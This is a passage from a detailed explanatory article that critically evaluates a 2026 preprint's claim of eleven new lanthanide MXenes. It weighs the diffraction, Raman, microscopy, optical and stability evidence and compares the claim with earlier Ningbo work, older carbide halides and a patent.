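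EDX also detected very little oxygen, although the sample had spent about ten seconds in air on its way into the microscope. The X-rays typically come from a depth of up to about a micrometre, so an oxide film a few nanometres thick could have gone unnoticed.

Chemists use the Raman spectrum to test the bonds. They shine a laser on the powder, and a tiny part of the light comes back with less energy because it has set the atoms vibrating. The energy lost, measured in inverse centimetres (cm⁻¹), depends on the masses of the atoms and the stiffness of their bonds. An M2CT2 crystal has only four such vibrations, two with the atoms moving perpendicular to the sheet and two with them moving along it.

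The yttrium fluoride was the trial case. Calculations predicted its four vibrations at about 138, 245, 320 and 367 cm⁻¹, and the team found all four, though the strongest was at 254 cm⁻¹ instead of 245. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues attribute the difference to the layer repeat, which is shorter in the sample (0.629 nanometres) than in the calculation (0.635), so the bonds are slightly stiffer than calculated.

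For Tm2CF2, the measured Raman peaks closely match the calculated ones, with no measurable shift in the strongest. The measured layer repeat is larger than the calculated one, whereas for the yttrium compound it was smaller by twice as much. By the same reasoning, the strongest peak should have moved down by 4 or 5 cm⁻¹, a shift that would be easy to miss among overlapping peaks. The agreement is good evidence that the sheets have the expected structure, but it doesn't show how pure the sample is, because the height of a Raman peak depends on how strongly a substance scatters light as well as on how much of it there is.

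The most direct evidence comes from scanning transmission electron microscopy (STEM), in which a beam narrower than an atom scans a very thin slice of the crystal. Linköping University says ARTEMI, Sweden's national infrastructure for advanced electron microscopy, made the analysis possible. Side views of Tm2CF2 show evenly repeated layers in the order the diffraction model predicts.

Heavy atoms dominate such images. In the most common type, brightness rises roughly with the atomic number to the power of 1.7, so fluorine would be about 3% as bright as thulium, and carbon less than 2%. The images therefore show where the thulium layers are, but the evidence for the positions of the fluorine and carbon comes mainly from the fitted model and the Raman spectrum. A good image also doesn't show that the powder is pure, because it covers only a tiny part of one grain, and even a very impure powder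 can contain one good grain.

### The bromides and their carbon

Bromine is much heavier than fluorine, so it shows up in the images. In Ho2CBr2 it should be about a third as bright as holmium, and the team's side views show bromine layers on both faces of each sheet. The preprint's caption appears to mislabel these images as Pr2CBr2, since the text and the accompanying structural model identify them as Ho2CBr2. Diffraction also supports the identification, because the crystal's dimensions almost match those of Y2CBr2.

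The images of Pr2CBr2 show the same stacking, and the bromine is visible. This evidence matters more than it does for the holmium compound, because the older compounds gave less reason to expect such sheets with a metal atom as large as praseodymium. The images leave little doubt that the layers exist. It is harder to establish whether each sheet contains single carbon atoms, because carbon supplies only six of the 194 electrons in a formula unit and barely shows up in X-ray measurements.

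At least two other kinds of solid have slabs similar to those of M2CBr2 and the same 1:1 ratio of metal to bromine. One has pairs of carbon atoms in place of single ones. The cell dimensions measured by Schwanitz‐Schüller and Simon give a layer repeat of 0.982 nanometres for Gd2CBr2 and 0.984 nanometres for Gd2C2Br2, which has the carbon pairs. Their first diffraction peaks are 0.01° apart, too close for an ordinary instrument to separate.

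The rest of the pattern does distinguish them. Carbon pairs stretch the sheet by about 6% in one direction, so a single peak at 47.6° in Gd2CBr2 becomes two in Gd2C2Br2, near 45.4° and 47.4°. This splitting is worth looking for in the new bromides, especially for praseodymium, because its neighbour cerium forms the carbon-pair compound, as *Antiferromagnetic ordering and magnetic structure of the layered cerium carbide halides, Ce2C2X2* (2002) describes. The cerium slabs also stack in two ways.

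The other look-alike contains no carbon. An example is erbium monochloride (ErCl), from which Fang and colleagues made Er2CCl2. They followed that reaction with X-rays from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense beams. Above 670 °C the graphite peak disappeared and the first ErCl peak moved to a lower angle, which by Bragg's law means the layers repeat at a larger distance. Carbon was entering the slabs and pushing them apart.

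Fang and colleagues then confirmed the bond between erbium and carbon by X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy, the same measurement of inner electrons they had used for the charge on erbium. The Linköping preprint does not include this test among those it lists for all its new compounds. Its evidence for the carbon is the Raman spectra and the fitted dimensions, which agree well with the calculated ones.

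The Raman evidence is also indirect. The carbon atom sits at the centre of the sheet and, by symmetry, stays still in all four vibrations, so the spectrum depends on the stiffness of its bonds but not on its mass. A pair of carbon atoms would add a vibration above 1,000 cm⁻¹. A wider scan could rule out such a pair, unless peaks from soot in the same region hid that vibration.

### The other eight

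For the remaining eight compounds, the supplement has diffraction patterns, EDX, Raman and optical spectra, and ordinary electron micrographs, which show the shapes of grains but not the atomic layers. The identification of these compounds therefore depends mainly on diffraction from powders that may be mixtures. How convincing this evidence is depends partly on how closely each compound resembles one that someone has already characterised.

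| New compound | Layer images in the main text | Closest comparison | Strength of the identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho2CBr2 | yes | Y2CBr2, nearly the same size | very strong |
| Tm2CF2 | yes | Ho2CF2, slightly larger | strong, despite the low purity |
| Pr2CBr2 | yes | Gd2CBr2, clearly smaller | strong for the layers, less so for the carbon |
| Tb2CBr2 | no | Gd2CBr2, slightly larger | good |
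| Tb2CF2 | no | Gd2CF2 and Ho2CF2, one on each side in size | good |
| Tm2CBr2 | no | Er2CBr2 from Ningbo, slightly larger | good |
| Nd2CBr2, Sm2CBr2 | no | Pr2CBr2 and Gd2CBr2, one on each side in size | fair |
| Pr2CF2, Nd2CF2, Sm2CF2 | no | Gd2CF2, smaller | the most dependent on diffraction |

The fluorides of praseodymium, neodymium and samarium need the most scrutiny. They have no close precedent, and the team's images of a large-metal compound show a bromide rather than a fluoride. Trifluoride impurities are likely, as with yttrium, but the first strong trifluoride peaks are at about 24°. A clear peak near 14° that fits the rest of the diffraction pattern would therefore be good evidence that the MXene was made, even if its purity were low.

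The ratio of thulium to bromine in Tm2CBr2 is hard to measure with EDX because two of the main X-ray signals, at 1.46 kiloelectronvolts for thulium and 1.48 for bromine, are too close for the usual detector to separate. A reliable measurement uses the signals at higher energies, 7.2 kiloelectronvolts for thulium and 11.9 for bromine, which require a more energetic electron beam.

### What impurities do to other measurements

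A purity of 54% is enough to identify a compound, but it complicates measurements that average over the whole powder, to a degree that depends on the property being measured.

The impurities affect the colour and band gap results less than one might expect. TmF3 absorbs visible light only in narrow lines, so it could not produce the broad absorption edge that the team used to derive a band gap of 2.07 eV for Tm2CF2. The carbide is probably metallic, so it would absorb at all visible energies. That would darken the powder and could shift the estimated gap somewhat, but it would not create an edge either. The green colour of the fresh powder also fits the MXene, since Y2CF2 is green too and yttrium ions have no colour of their own.

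Electrical measurements on a pressed pellet would be much less reliable. If the grains of metallic carbide touched, most of the current would flow through them, and the pellet would seem to conduct far better than the MXene does.

Magnetic measurements are the most vulnerable to impurities, because a magnetometer adds up the contributions of all the atoms in the sample. In the crystalline part of the Tm2CF2 powder, impurities make up 46% of the weight and contain between 42 and 47% of the thulium atoms, depending on how that weight is divided between carbide and fluoride. Even a small impurity can distort the result if it is ferromagnetic, meaning that its atomic magnets line up and reinforce one another. Mattausch and colleagues found that Pr2CBr, which has half as much bromine as Pr2CBr2, becomes ferromagnetic below 13.8 kelvins. Pr2CBr2 could easily turn into Pr2CBr by losing bromine,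 and a few per cent of Pr2CBr in a sample might make the whole powder look weakly ferromagnetic.

Neutron diffraction avoids much of this trouble, and the study of the cerium compounds used it. Neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei, and carbon scatters them almost as strongly as thulium does, so they can show whether a sheet contains single carbon atoms or pairs. Neutrons also respond to magnetic order, which can produce extra peaks that researchers can match to one substance in the mixture. The method would be harder to use with samarium, because natural samarium absorbs neutrons very strongly.

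## What are their electronic and magnetic properties?

The Linköping team measured how its powders reflect light, and the results support the prediction that the new compounds are semiconductors. Their magnetism has so far only been calculated. The only magnetic measurement cited in the preprint's main text dates from 1992 and concerns Ho2CF2, which is not one of the eleven.

### From reflected light to a band gap

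A semiconductor absorbs a photon only if the photon has enough energy to lift an electron across the band gap. A photon's energy in electronvolts is about 1240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres, so a semiconductor with a gap of 2.07 eV absorbs only light with a wavelength of 599 nanometres (orange) or shorter.

In a clear crystal, a chemist can simply measure how much light gets through. A powder scatters light in all directions, so the chemist measures the fraction R that comes back from a layer too thick for light to pass through. The Kubelka–Munk function, which Paul Kubelka and Franz Munk developed in 1931 for paint, converts this fraction into a measure of absorption:

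F(R) = (1 − R)² / 2R = K / S

K is a measure of how strongly the powder absorbs light, and S of how strongly the powder scatters it. If S hardly changes across the spectrum, F rises and falls with the absorption. A powder that reflects 80% of the light has an F of 0.025, and one that reflects 20% has an F of 1.6, which is 64 times as high.

Absorption rises gradually near the gap, so chemists usually use a Tauc plot to find where the rise begins. This is a graph of either (F × E)² or the square root of F × E against the photon energy E. The chemist extends the straight part of the curve down to the energy axis and reads the gap there.

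*Nanocomposites of Titanium Dioxide and Peripherally Substituted Phthalocyanines* explains that the squared form gives a direct gap and the square root an indirect one. A photon alone can lift an electron across a direct gap, but crossing an indirect gap also requires a vibration of the crystal to change the electron's momentum. The squared form usually gives a larger gap value from the same spectrum, and the team does not specify in the preprint's main text which form it used.

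| Compound and source | Measured gap | Calculated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tm2CF2, Linköping | 2.07 eV | 2.02 eV |
| Y2CF2, Linköping | 2.09 eV | 1.96 eV |
| Gd2CCl2, Ningbo (2024) | 0.39 eV | 0.38 eV |
| Lu2CCl2, Ningbo (2024) | 1.22 eV | 1.01 eV |

The agreement for Tm2CF2, within 0.05 eV, is closer than the method can reliably achieve. Druffel and colleagues measured 1.9 eV for Y2CF2 in 2019, so two laboratories' results for the same compound differ by almost 0.2 eV. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues suggest that impurities, defects and how the Tauc line is drawn account for the differences in Y2CF2. The thulium sample was much less pure than the yttrium one, so its better agreement is probably partly luck.

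The colour is also a little odd, because a powder with a gap near 2.1 eV should reflect orange and red light, but both fluorides look green. Something in them probably absorbs red light too, perhaps defects that give electrons energy levels inside the gap. This absorption raises the curve before the main edge begins, so a line drawn straight to the axis gives too small a gap. *Post-Synthesis Heat Treatment Induces Polymorphic Homogenization and Band-Tail Narrowing*, a study of titanium dioxide, corrected for this by fitting a second line to the region before the edge and taking the point where the two lines cross as the gap. The same correction would help with a powder that contains a dark metallic carbide.

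The spectra are good evidence that the two fluorides are semiconductors, because even an error of 0.2 eV would leave a gap far from zero. The second decimal place of the gap values means little.

### Gaps across the family

The team also calculated band gaps for all 45 yttrium and lanthanide compounds in its theoretical survey. Ordinary density functional theory underestimates band gaps, so the team used a version called HSE06, which takes more computation. It also added the +U correction to keep the 4f electrons from spreading out too much. Most of the calculated gaps lie between 1 and 2 eV, a range that includes silicon's 1.12 eV.

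Gd2CF2, for example, has a calculated band gap of 1.86 eV. Its highest filled levels belong mainly to carbon, and its lowest empty levels mainly to gadolinium. The 4f electrons lie about 10 eV below the highest filled levels in Gd2CF2 and about 6 eV below them in Nd2CF2, so they have little effect on the gap.

The gap in Gd2CF2 is indirect, but a direct jump takes only slightly more energy. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues find this in all the compounds with indirect gaps and see it as an advantage for devices, because such materials absorb light almost as if their gaps were direct. The energy difference is small because the top filled band is nearly flat, meaning that its energy barely changes with the electron's momentum. However, the flat band also makes holes, the positive charges left by missing electrons, move slowly under a voltage, so the compounds might conduct holes poorly.

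The preprint is inconsistent about which of the 45 compounds are not semiconductors. One passage lists only Ce2CCl2 and Ce2CBr2, but another describes all the cerium and ytterbium compounds as half-metals, which conduct electrons of one spin direction and have a band gap for the other. The number of conducting compounds is therefore either two or at least six. The team made none of them, so the eleven new compounds are semiconductors in either case.

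In 2024, Fang and colleagues in Ningbo reported optical gaps of 0.32 to 1.22 eV for their chlorides and bromides. The gaps were larger in compounds with more 4f electrons and smaller when bromine replaced chlorine. Their calculations agreed well with these measurements. But when the work appeared in *Nature* in July 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave the range as 1.26 to 1.71 eV, entirely above the earlier one. If both ranges describe the same compounds, the close match between measurement and calculation in 2024 was misleading. The new range fits the Linköping calculations better.

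The Ningbo group also measured electrical resistivities of 0.329 to 36.1 ohm-centimetres at room temperature, about 8,000 to 900,000 times that of the best Ti3C2Tx. Such high values are expected if the lanthanide compounds are not metals. They are still very low for a pure semiconductor with such a gap, since pure silicon has a resistivity above 100,000 ohm-centimetres. Defects or impurities presumably supply most of the mobile electrons. The preprint's main text gives no resistivity for the Linköping compounds.

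### Which of the 45 should be stable?

The team used the same survey to ask which compounds chemists could make, and it applied three tests.

The figure of 0.12 eV per atom for Pr2CBr2 is its energy above the convex hull, which compares a compound's stability with that of competing substances. A value of zero means that no mixture of other substances is more stable. A positive value means that the compound would release energy by turning into a more stable mixture, although this may happen too slowly to matter, as when diamond turns into graphite. Researchers commonly use this measure to look for new MXenes, as Park, Lee and colleagues (2024) do in *Active Learning Framework for Expediting the Search of Thermodynamically Stable MXenes*.

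A structure is dynamically stable if any small movement of its atoms produces forces that pull them back towards their positions. If some movement lowers the energy instead, the calculation gives an imaginary frequency, and the atoms would slide into another arrangement. Similarly, the whole crystal is mechanically stable if stretching or shearing it slightly in any direction raises its energy.

Forty-three compounds passed all three tests. Only the chloride and bromide of lanthanum failed, because they had imaginary frequencies. The team had made 17 of the 43 and describes the other 26 as hypothetical, but other researchers have already made at least seven of those 26. Two of the seven, Gd2CCl2 and Lu2CCl2, are in the team's own Treasure Chest.

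| Halogen | Metals in compounds that others have made | Metals in the remaining candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Fluorine | – | lanthanum, cerium, europium, dysprosium, erbium, ytterbium, lutetium |
| Chlorine | gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, holmium, erbium, lutetium | cerium, praseodymium, neodymium, samarium, europium, thulium, ytterbium |
| Bromine | erbium | cerium, europium, dysprosium, ytterbium, lutetium |

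That leaves at most 19 compounds that no one has made, and fewer if the Ningbo work also included the bromides of dysprosium and lutetium. The most likely to succeed are the fluorides of dysprosium and erbium and the chloride of thulium, because chemists have already made the matching compounds of both a slightly larger and a slightly smaller metal. Compounds of cerium, europium and ytterbium are riskier because the charge of these metals can vary.

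### Is 0.2 eV too generous?

The team accepted any compound up to 0.2 eV per atom above the hull because chemists have made many materials in that range. All 45 compounds appear to have met this limit, so it did not help separate good candidates from bad ones. The lanthanum compounds failed for another reason.

The existing bromides support a limit lower than 0.2 eV per atom. The four values in the preprint's main text run from 0.07 to 0.12, so they give no information about compounds between 0.12 and 0.2. Failed attempts would be as useful as successes, because a limit is informative only if compounds above it usually can't be made.

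A stricter limit would have rejected real compounds. Biby and Musgrave use a limit of 0.07 eV per atom for carbides and allow 0.2 only for nitrides. At 0.07, Ho2CBr2 would barely pass, and the carbide bromides of terbium, gadolinium and praseodymium would fail, although all three exist. Neither limit was designed for carbide bromides, which are not ordinary carbides.

The calculated values are also uncertain. Biby and Musgrave compared their results for 72 MXene sheets with those in another database, which used a different version of density functional theory. The energies above the hull differed by 0.08 eV per atom on average. An error of that size could move Pr2CBr2 from 0.12 eV per atom to 0.04 or 0.20. The survey is better read as a reason to try most of these compounds than as a prediction that 26 specific ones will form.

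### Why bare sheets look impossible to make

All 1,040 single sheets in Biby and Musgrave's November 2026 dataset are above the hull and beyond the accepted limits, so none should form at equilibrium under ordinary conditions. A sheet of yttrium carbide, Y2C, is 0.40 eV per atom above the hull, more than three times the value for Pr2CBr2.

A bare Y2C sheet has no terminations, so each yttrium atom touches carbon on one side and nothing on the other. In a compound such as Y2CF2, fluorine uses up the spare electrons and binds the surface metal firmly.

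Bare surfaces raise a sheet's energy, but the increase per atom is smaller in thicker sheets because more atoms share the same two surfaces. Hf2C is 0.66 eV per atom above the hull, Hf3C2 is 0.37 and Hf4C3 is 0.27. Bare Ti3C2, the core of the standard MXene, is 0.35 eV above the hull, yet laboratories routinely make its terminated form. The dataset therefore shows that unterminated sheets are very unstable, but it doesn't rule out making MXenes with terminated surfaces.

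Y2C could decompose only into yttrium, carbon and other yttrium carbides, whereas Y2CF2 could also form yttrium fluoride, which is extremely stable. So terminations don't automatically make a sheet stable, and the Linköping team had to calculate the stability of each compound separately.

The 45 calculations are for solid stacks, and separating the sheets takes energy. Druffel and colleagues calculated that energy as 0.90 joules per square metre for Y2CF2, or roughly 0.13 eV per atom. For Y2CCl2, it is only about 0.02 eV per atom. A fluoride that is stable as a stack may therefore be well above the hull as a single sheet, while a chloride's stability hardly changes.

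Biby and Musgrave also calculate that 115 of their 1,040 sheets become stable somewhere between 500 and 2000 K, including Y2C at 1800 K. They estimate the effect of heat with a formula that Musgrave and others published in 2018 for crystalline solids, so the estimate is less certain for sheets one unit thick. If heat also favours the terminated compounds, the high temperatures of the Linköping reaction would help the bromides form, since their energies at absolute zero are only slightly above the hull.

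### How 4f electrons can make a magnet

The spin of each unpaired 4f electron in a lanthanide contributes about one Bohr magneton, a unit of magnetic moment. Gadolinium has seven of these electrons and a calculated moment of 6.9 Bohr magnetons in these compounds, the largest in the survey. Europium's calculated moment is about 6.5, between the six expected for Eu³⁺ and the seven expected for Eu²⁺.

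The survey lists only the spin part of the magnetic moment. In most lanthanides, the electrons' orbital motion adds to this or subtracts from it. A holmium ion has four unpaired electrons, but its full moment can reach 10 Bohr magnetons. Gadolinium has no orbital part, so its calculated moment can be compared directly with a measurement.

A solid can contain strongly magnetic atoms and still have no overall magnetisation. At high temperatures the atomic magnets point in random directions and cancel out, a state called paramagnetism. On cooling, interactions between neighbours may line them up. In a ferromagnet they all point the same way, whereas in an antiferromagnet those in neighbouring atoms or layers point in opposite directions, so the solid is ordered but has no overall magnetisation.

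Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues predicted each compound's magnetic order by calculating the energies of several spin arrangements and picking the lowest. The predicted order depends mainly on the metal and hardly on the halogen.

| Predicted order | Metals, with the number of 4f electrons in the 3+ ion | Compounds made by the team |
|---|---|---|
| None | yttrium (0), lanthanum (0), lutetium (14) | the three yttrium compounds |
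| Ferromagnetic | cerium (1), neodymium (3), erbium (11), ytterbium (13) | Nd2CF2, Nd2CBr2 |
| Antiferromagnetic | praseodymium (2), samarium (5), europium (6), gadolinium (7), terbium (8), dysprosium (9), holmium (10), thulium (12) | fluorides and bromides of praseodymium, samarium, gadolinium, terbium, holmium and thulium |

Only the two neodymium compounds among the eleven new ones should therefore be ferromagnets, and the other nine should be antiferromagnets. The team points out that the four ferromagnetic metals all have an odd number of 4f electrons, but so do samarium, gadolinium and dysprosium, so an odd number does not always mean ferromagnetism.

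The half-metals would be the most unusual members of the family. In the cerium and ytterbium compounds, the 4f levels lie close to the highest filled levels and mix with those of carbon. Electrons of one spin direction can then move freely while those of the other face an energy gap, so a thin layer could act as a spin filter. In *Two-Dimensional Half-Metallic and Semiconducting Lanthanide-Based MXenes*, Bai, Xue and colleagues (2022) had already calculated the properties of single lanthanide MXene sheets, bare or covered with fluorine or hydroxyl groups, and found both half-metals and semiconductors. But the prediction of half-metals depends on the exact energy of the 4f levels, which is hard to calculate, especially for metals that can change their charge.

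### What has been measured

The 1992 study found that Ho2CF2 becomes antiferromagnetic at 3.7 kelvins, or about −269 °C. The Linköping calculation also predicts antiferromagnetism, so it agrees with the one measurement cited in the preprint. This is a weak test, however, because the calculations predict the same order for eight of the twelve magnetic metals.

Such a low temperature means the holmium atoms barely influence one another. Their 4f electrons stay close to their own atoms, and a semiconductor has few mobile electrons to carry the influence between atoms. The features that allow these compounds to be magnetic semiconductors may therefore also keep their ordering temperatures low. Ho2CF2 is paramagnetic above 3.7 kelvins, so a device that relied on its magnetic order would need cooling with liquid helium.

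It also makes the order hard to predict. The thermal energy at 3.7 kelvins is about 0.0003 eV per atom, so the competing arrangements of spins probably differ very little in energy. Many errors cancel when researchers compare two arrangements in the same crystal, but the result can still depend on the correction they choose for the 4f electrons. *Exploring the magnetic landscape of easily exfoliable two dimensional materials* also warns that density functional theory can describe magnetism from localised d and f electrons poorly. For example, the Linköping calculations predict that the gadolinium compounds are antiferromagnetic, while those of Fang and colleagues predict that Gd2CCl2 is ferromagnetic.

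The preprint's abstract does not clearly separate measured properties from calculated ones. It says "experiments and theory" reveal both semiconducting behaviour and diverse magnetic states, but the experiments described in the main text support only the semiconducting behaviour. The summary at the end is more precise and calls the magnetic states "predicted".

Linköping University writes that with rare-earth metals MXenes "can also become magnetic". This is a reasonable claim about what the metals make possible, and Ho2CF2 already shows magnetic order. But it doesn't establish that any of the eleven new compounds is a ferromagnet, which is what most readers will take "magnetic" to mean. The announcement mentions no magnetic measurement or ordering temperature, though the *Science* paper has two more authors than the preprint and may include further experiments. The most direct challenge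 to the predictions comes from Fang and colleagues in Ningbo, who measured ferromagnetic behaviour in compounds of gadolinium and holmium, two metals for which the Linköping calculations predict antiferromagnetism.

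## Were these the first rare-earth MXenes?

Rare-earth MXenes already existed when the Linköping team announced its eleven. Druffel and colleagues in North Carolina made Y2CF2, which contains the rare earth yttrium, in 2019. Fang and colleagues in Ningbo reported MXenes of six lanthanides in October 2024, almost two years before the Linköping preprint. The Linköping team still appears to have been the first to make nine of its eleven compounds and to make M2CT2 MXenes from praseodymium, neodymium, samarium and thulium.

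"First" can refer to making a compound, calling it an MXene, or adding a new metal to the MXene family. Gadolinium has a different date for each. Schwanitz‐Schüller and Simon made Gd2CBr2 in 1985, before the word "MXene" existed. Fang and colleagues called their gadolinium compounds MXenes in 2024. In 2026, Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues listed gadolinium among seven metals that their work adds to the family.

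### The Ningbo synthesis

Fang and colleagues start by making a layered solid that has everything in the MXene except the carbon. This is a lanthanide monohalide, such as erbium monochloride (ErCl), which consists of T-M-M-T slabs. Copper chloride or copper bromide supplies the halogen:

2 M + CuT2 → 2 MT + Cu

Each pair of metal atoms in the monohalide has four spare electrons. According to Fang and colleagues, these electrons sit between the two metal layers and belong to no particular atom, which makes the monohalide an electride.

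In the second step, carbon atoms from graphite each take up four of these electrons. The resulting carbon ions have a charge of 4−, and the slabs, which have lost the electrons, are now positive. The attraction between the two draws the carbon into gaps surrounded by six metal atoms:

M2T2 + C → M2CT2

The group used lanthanide hydride powders as the source of the metal. They ground the hydride with the copper salt for half an hour, pressed the mixture into a disk one centimetre wide and sealed it with graphite in an evacuated quartz tube. A furnace heated the tube by 5 °C a minute and held it at the reaction temperature for 12 hours. In the erbium reaction, ErCl formed between 230 and 670 °C, before carbon entered the slabs.

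The ErCl intermediate may not be a pure electride, because some hydrogen from the hydride powder could stay in it and take up part of the spare electrons. A 1987 paper by Thomas Schleid and Gerd Meyer describes two forms of lutetium monochloride, one stabilised by carbon (Lu2CCl2) and one by hydrogen (LuClHx). The final product can still be the same if the carbon drives the hydrogen out.

The reaction also leaves one copper atom for every unit of MXene. With Er2CCl2, copper makes up about 13% of the powder by weight, and the procedure in the 2024 preprint has no step to remove it. The Linköping reaction leaves no copper, although its samples contain other impurities.

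### Comparing the compounds

Fang and colleagues give the composition of their MXenes as M2CT2, where M is gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, holmium, erbium or lutetium and T is chlorine or bromine. Taken literally, this means twelve compounds. They describe the six chlorides as a series but discuss only one bromide, Er2CBr2, individually. Their descriptions of the optical and magnetic measurements cover both halogens, which makes it more likely that they made all twelve.

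| Metal | Linköping, 2026 | Ningbo, 2024 | Older M2CT2 carbide halide | First M2CT2 compound presented as an MXene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praseodymium | fluoride, bromide | – | – | Linköping |
| Neodymium | fluoride, bromide | – | – | Linköping |
| Samarium | fluoride, bromide | – | – | Linköping |
| Gadolinium | fluoride, bromide | chloride, bromide | 1985 | Ningbo |
| Terbium | fluoride, bromide | chloride, bromide | – | Ningbo |
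| Dysprosium | – | chloride, bromide | – | Ningbo |
| Holmium | fluoride, bromide | chloride, bromide | 1992 | Ningbo |
| Erbium | – | chloride, bromide | – | Ningbo |
| Thulium | fluoride, bromide | – | – | Linköping |
| Lutetium | – | chloride, bromide | 1987 | Ningbo |

The two sets overlap only in the bromides of gadolinium, terbium and holmium. Gd2CBr2 is not among the eleven, so only Tb2CBr2 and Ho2CBr2 are in question. The Ningbo group probably made both first, but if the only bromide it made was that of erbium, this comparison does not weaken Linköping's claim to all eleven. The other nine, which are the five fluorides and the bromides of praseodymium, neodymium, samarium and thulium, do not appear in the Ningbo work.

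The Ningbo group's claims to be first also need some correction. 夏 and 黄 (2026), in *新型二维材料镧系MXene首次合成*, reported for China's *Science and Technology Daily* that the group had made lanthanide MXenes for the first time. The Chinese Academy of Sciences counted six "previously unreported" lanthanide MXenes, which matches the number of metals in the preprint but not the number of compounds. If the six are the chlorides, Schleid and Meyer had already described two of them, Lu2CCl2 in 1987 and Gd2CCl2 in 1994. Fang and colleagues cite the scandium and yttrium chlorides of 1986 but write that nobody had reported an attempt at lanthanide MXenes, although chemists had already made such compounds without calling them MXenes.

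### Could an older paper contain one of the eleven?

Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues cite no paper from the 1980s or 1990s for any of the eleven. This is only weak evidence that nobody had made them, because the team's list of 50 compounds is probably incomplete. Er2CCl2, for example, has the right structure and is described in a preprint the team cites, but it is missing from the list. If neither database contained Tb2CBr2, the team could easily have missed an old paper about it.

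The terbium compounds are the most likely to have an overlooked predecessor. Arndt Simon's group in Stuttgart reported the fluorides of gadolinium and holmium in 1991 and 1992, and had a reason to try terbium too. Natural gadolinium absorbs neutrons more strongly than any other element, which makes neutron diffraction very difficult, so researchers often choose terbium or holmium instead when they want to determine a magnetic structure.

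Such a report would be hard to find because the older papers use different notations. A chemist looking for Tb2CBr2 would also need to search for Tb2Br2C and TbBrC0.5, or search a crystal database by element. The fluorides have less old literature to check, since the 1991 paper calls Gd2CF2 the first gadolinium carbide fluoride.

### Did the work add seven metals?

Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues say their work adds all seven of the lanthanides they used to the MXene family. They acknowledge Fang and colleagues in the same sentence, but only for "structural data" on Er2CCl2 in a repository, apparently the preprint server. Fang and colleagues posted a full paper there with "Lanthanide MXenes" in its title, and it covers gadolinium, terbium and holmium as well as erbium.

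The Linköping team leaves erbium off its list of added metals, presumably because of that preprint. Gadolinium, terbium and holmium should come off the list for the same reason, which leaves praseodymium, neodymium, samarium and thulium. Terbium and holmium should come off even if the Ningbo group made only their chlorides, because the claim is about metals.

Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues rely on a 2023 review, co-written by Rosén, to decide which metals were new to MXenes. That review appeared a year before the Ningbo preprint, which may explain the oversight. The review already includes scandium and yttrium, so the team does not claim to have made the first rare-earth MXene.

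The team's wide definition of MXenes is also a problem for its claim to have added metals to the family. If the oxysulfides are MXenes, H. A. Eick made MXenes of all seven metals in 1958, and the eleven new compounds add none. The team can then claim only to have recognised that the metals belong in the family. A claim to have added metals through synthesis makes sense only for carbides, which add four.

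### Neodymium in a mixed-metal MXene

Even for neodymium, there is a rival claim to the first MXene. A US patent granted in June 2025, *Rare earth element MXenes and methods of making thereof* (2025), covers two MXenes containing both molybdenum and neodymium, Mo2NdC2 and Mo2.5Nd0.5C2.

Researchers had wanted rare-earth MXenes for years. ANR, France's research funding agency, describes a project, from a 2017 call, to etch them out of i-MAX phases, which are MAX phases in which two metals share each layer in a regular pattern. One partner, identified as IFM, appears to be the Linköping department where Rosén works. The project listed eleven rare earths, including all seven metals in the 2026 claim. *Atomically Layered and Ordered Rare-Earth i-MAX Phases*, published in 2019, describes these parent solids, in which the rare-earth atoms form a triangular grid over a honeycomb of molybdenum. But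 when chemists later etched such solids, the acid removed the rare earth along with the aluminium.

The patented method protects the neodymium by putting it in the middle of a thicker sheet. An M3C2 sheet has three metal layers, and the acid touches only the outer two. If these are molybdenum, the neodymium layer between them can survive. The structure depended on the proportions of the starting powders. A mixture with two molybdenum atoms per neodymium atom gave the unwanted i-MAX phase, while one with five gave the thicker structure.

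The inventors heated the powders to 1600 °C and etched the product in 48% hydrofluoric acid at 55 °C for four days. They then used tetramethylammonium hydroxide to separate the sheets into flakes. The flakes contained 0.7 ± 0.3 neodymium atoms for every two molybdenum atoms.

That ratio is suggestive, but it does not show where the neodymium is. Neodymium that dissolves in hydrofluoric acid forms solid neodymium fluoride, which is hard to wash away and could contribute to the signal. However, the patent mentions carbon and oxygen in the flakes but no fluorine. Images of the atomic layers would be better evidence. The patent also suggests that such MXenes may be magnetic at room temperature, but gives no magnetic measurements.

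If the patent is right, an MXene containing neodymium existed more than a year before the Linköping preprint. Linköping's claim would then hold only for an MXene whose sole metal is neodymium. The difference matters because at most one metal atom in three is neodymium in the patented compounds, and the molybdenum supplies extra electrons, so they need not be semiconductors.

Researchers had also predicted compounds like the new ones. Bai and colleagues studied single sheets in 2022. In 2024, *Pivotal Role of Surface Terminations in MXene Thermodynamic Stability* reported stable or nearly stable MXenes for every lanthanide it considered (all except promethium and ytterbium). Most of these MXenes had halogens on their surfaces, and almost all the candidates with oxygen there were unstable. Carbides of the larger metals looked less promising in the calculations. Nineteen of the 22 promising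 lanthanum compounds were nitrides, as were all the promising europium ones.

News of the Ningbo results spread slowly. In April 2025, six months after the preprint, Nykiel, Bedford and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Synthesis of Novel Rare-Earth MXenes Using Density Functional Theory* that nobody had yet evaluated the magnetic properties of rare-earth MXenes. Their group at Purdue University included the MXene specialist Babak Anasori. The Linköping team's incomplete account of the Ningbo work was therefore not unusual, although by then the team knew of the work and cited it.

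### Ferromagnets in Ningbo, antiferromagnets in Linköping

The Ningbo group was also the first to report magnetic measurements on compounds that it called lanthanide MXenes. Fang and colleagues cooled their powders to 2 kelvins and applied a magnetic field, which they then reduced and reversed. The magnetisation lagged behind the field and traced a loop, as in a ferromagnet, which stays partly magnetised after the field is removed. The effect disappeared on warming. The Curie temperatures, above which a ferromagnet loses its magnetic order, were between 36 and 60 kelvins.

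The Linköping calculations predict a different result for most of these metals. They also indicate that changing the halogen makes little difference, so the chlorides and bromides from Ningbo should be a fair test of this prediction.

| Metal | Linköping prediction | Ningbo result, 2024 | de Gennes factor | Ordering temperature scaled from Ho2CF2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadolinium | antiferromagnetic | ferromagnetic | 15.75 | 13 K |
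| Terbium | antiferromagnetic | ferromagnetic | 10.5 | 8.6 K |
| Dysprosium | antiferromagnetic | ferromagnetic | 7.1 | 5.8 K |
| Holmium | antiferromagnetic | ferromagnetic | 4.5 | 3.7 K (measured) |
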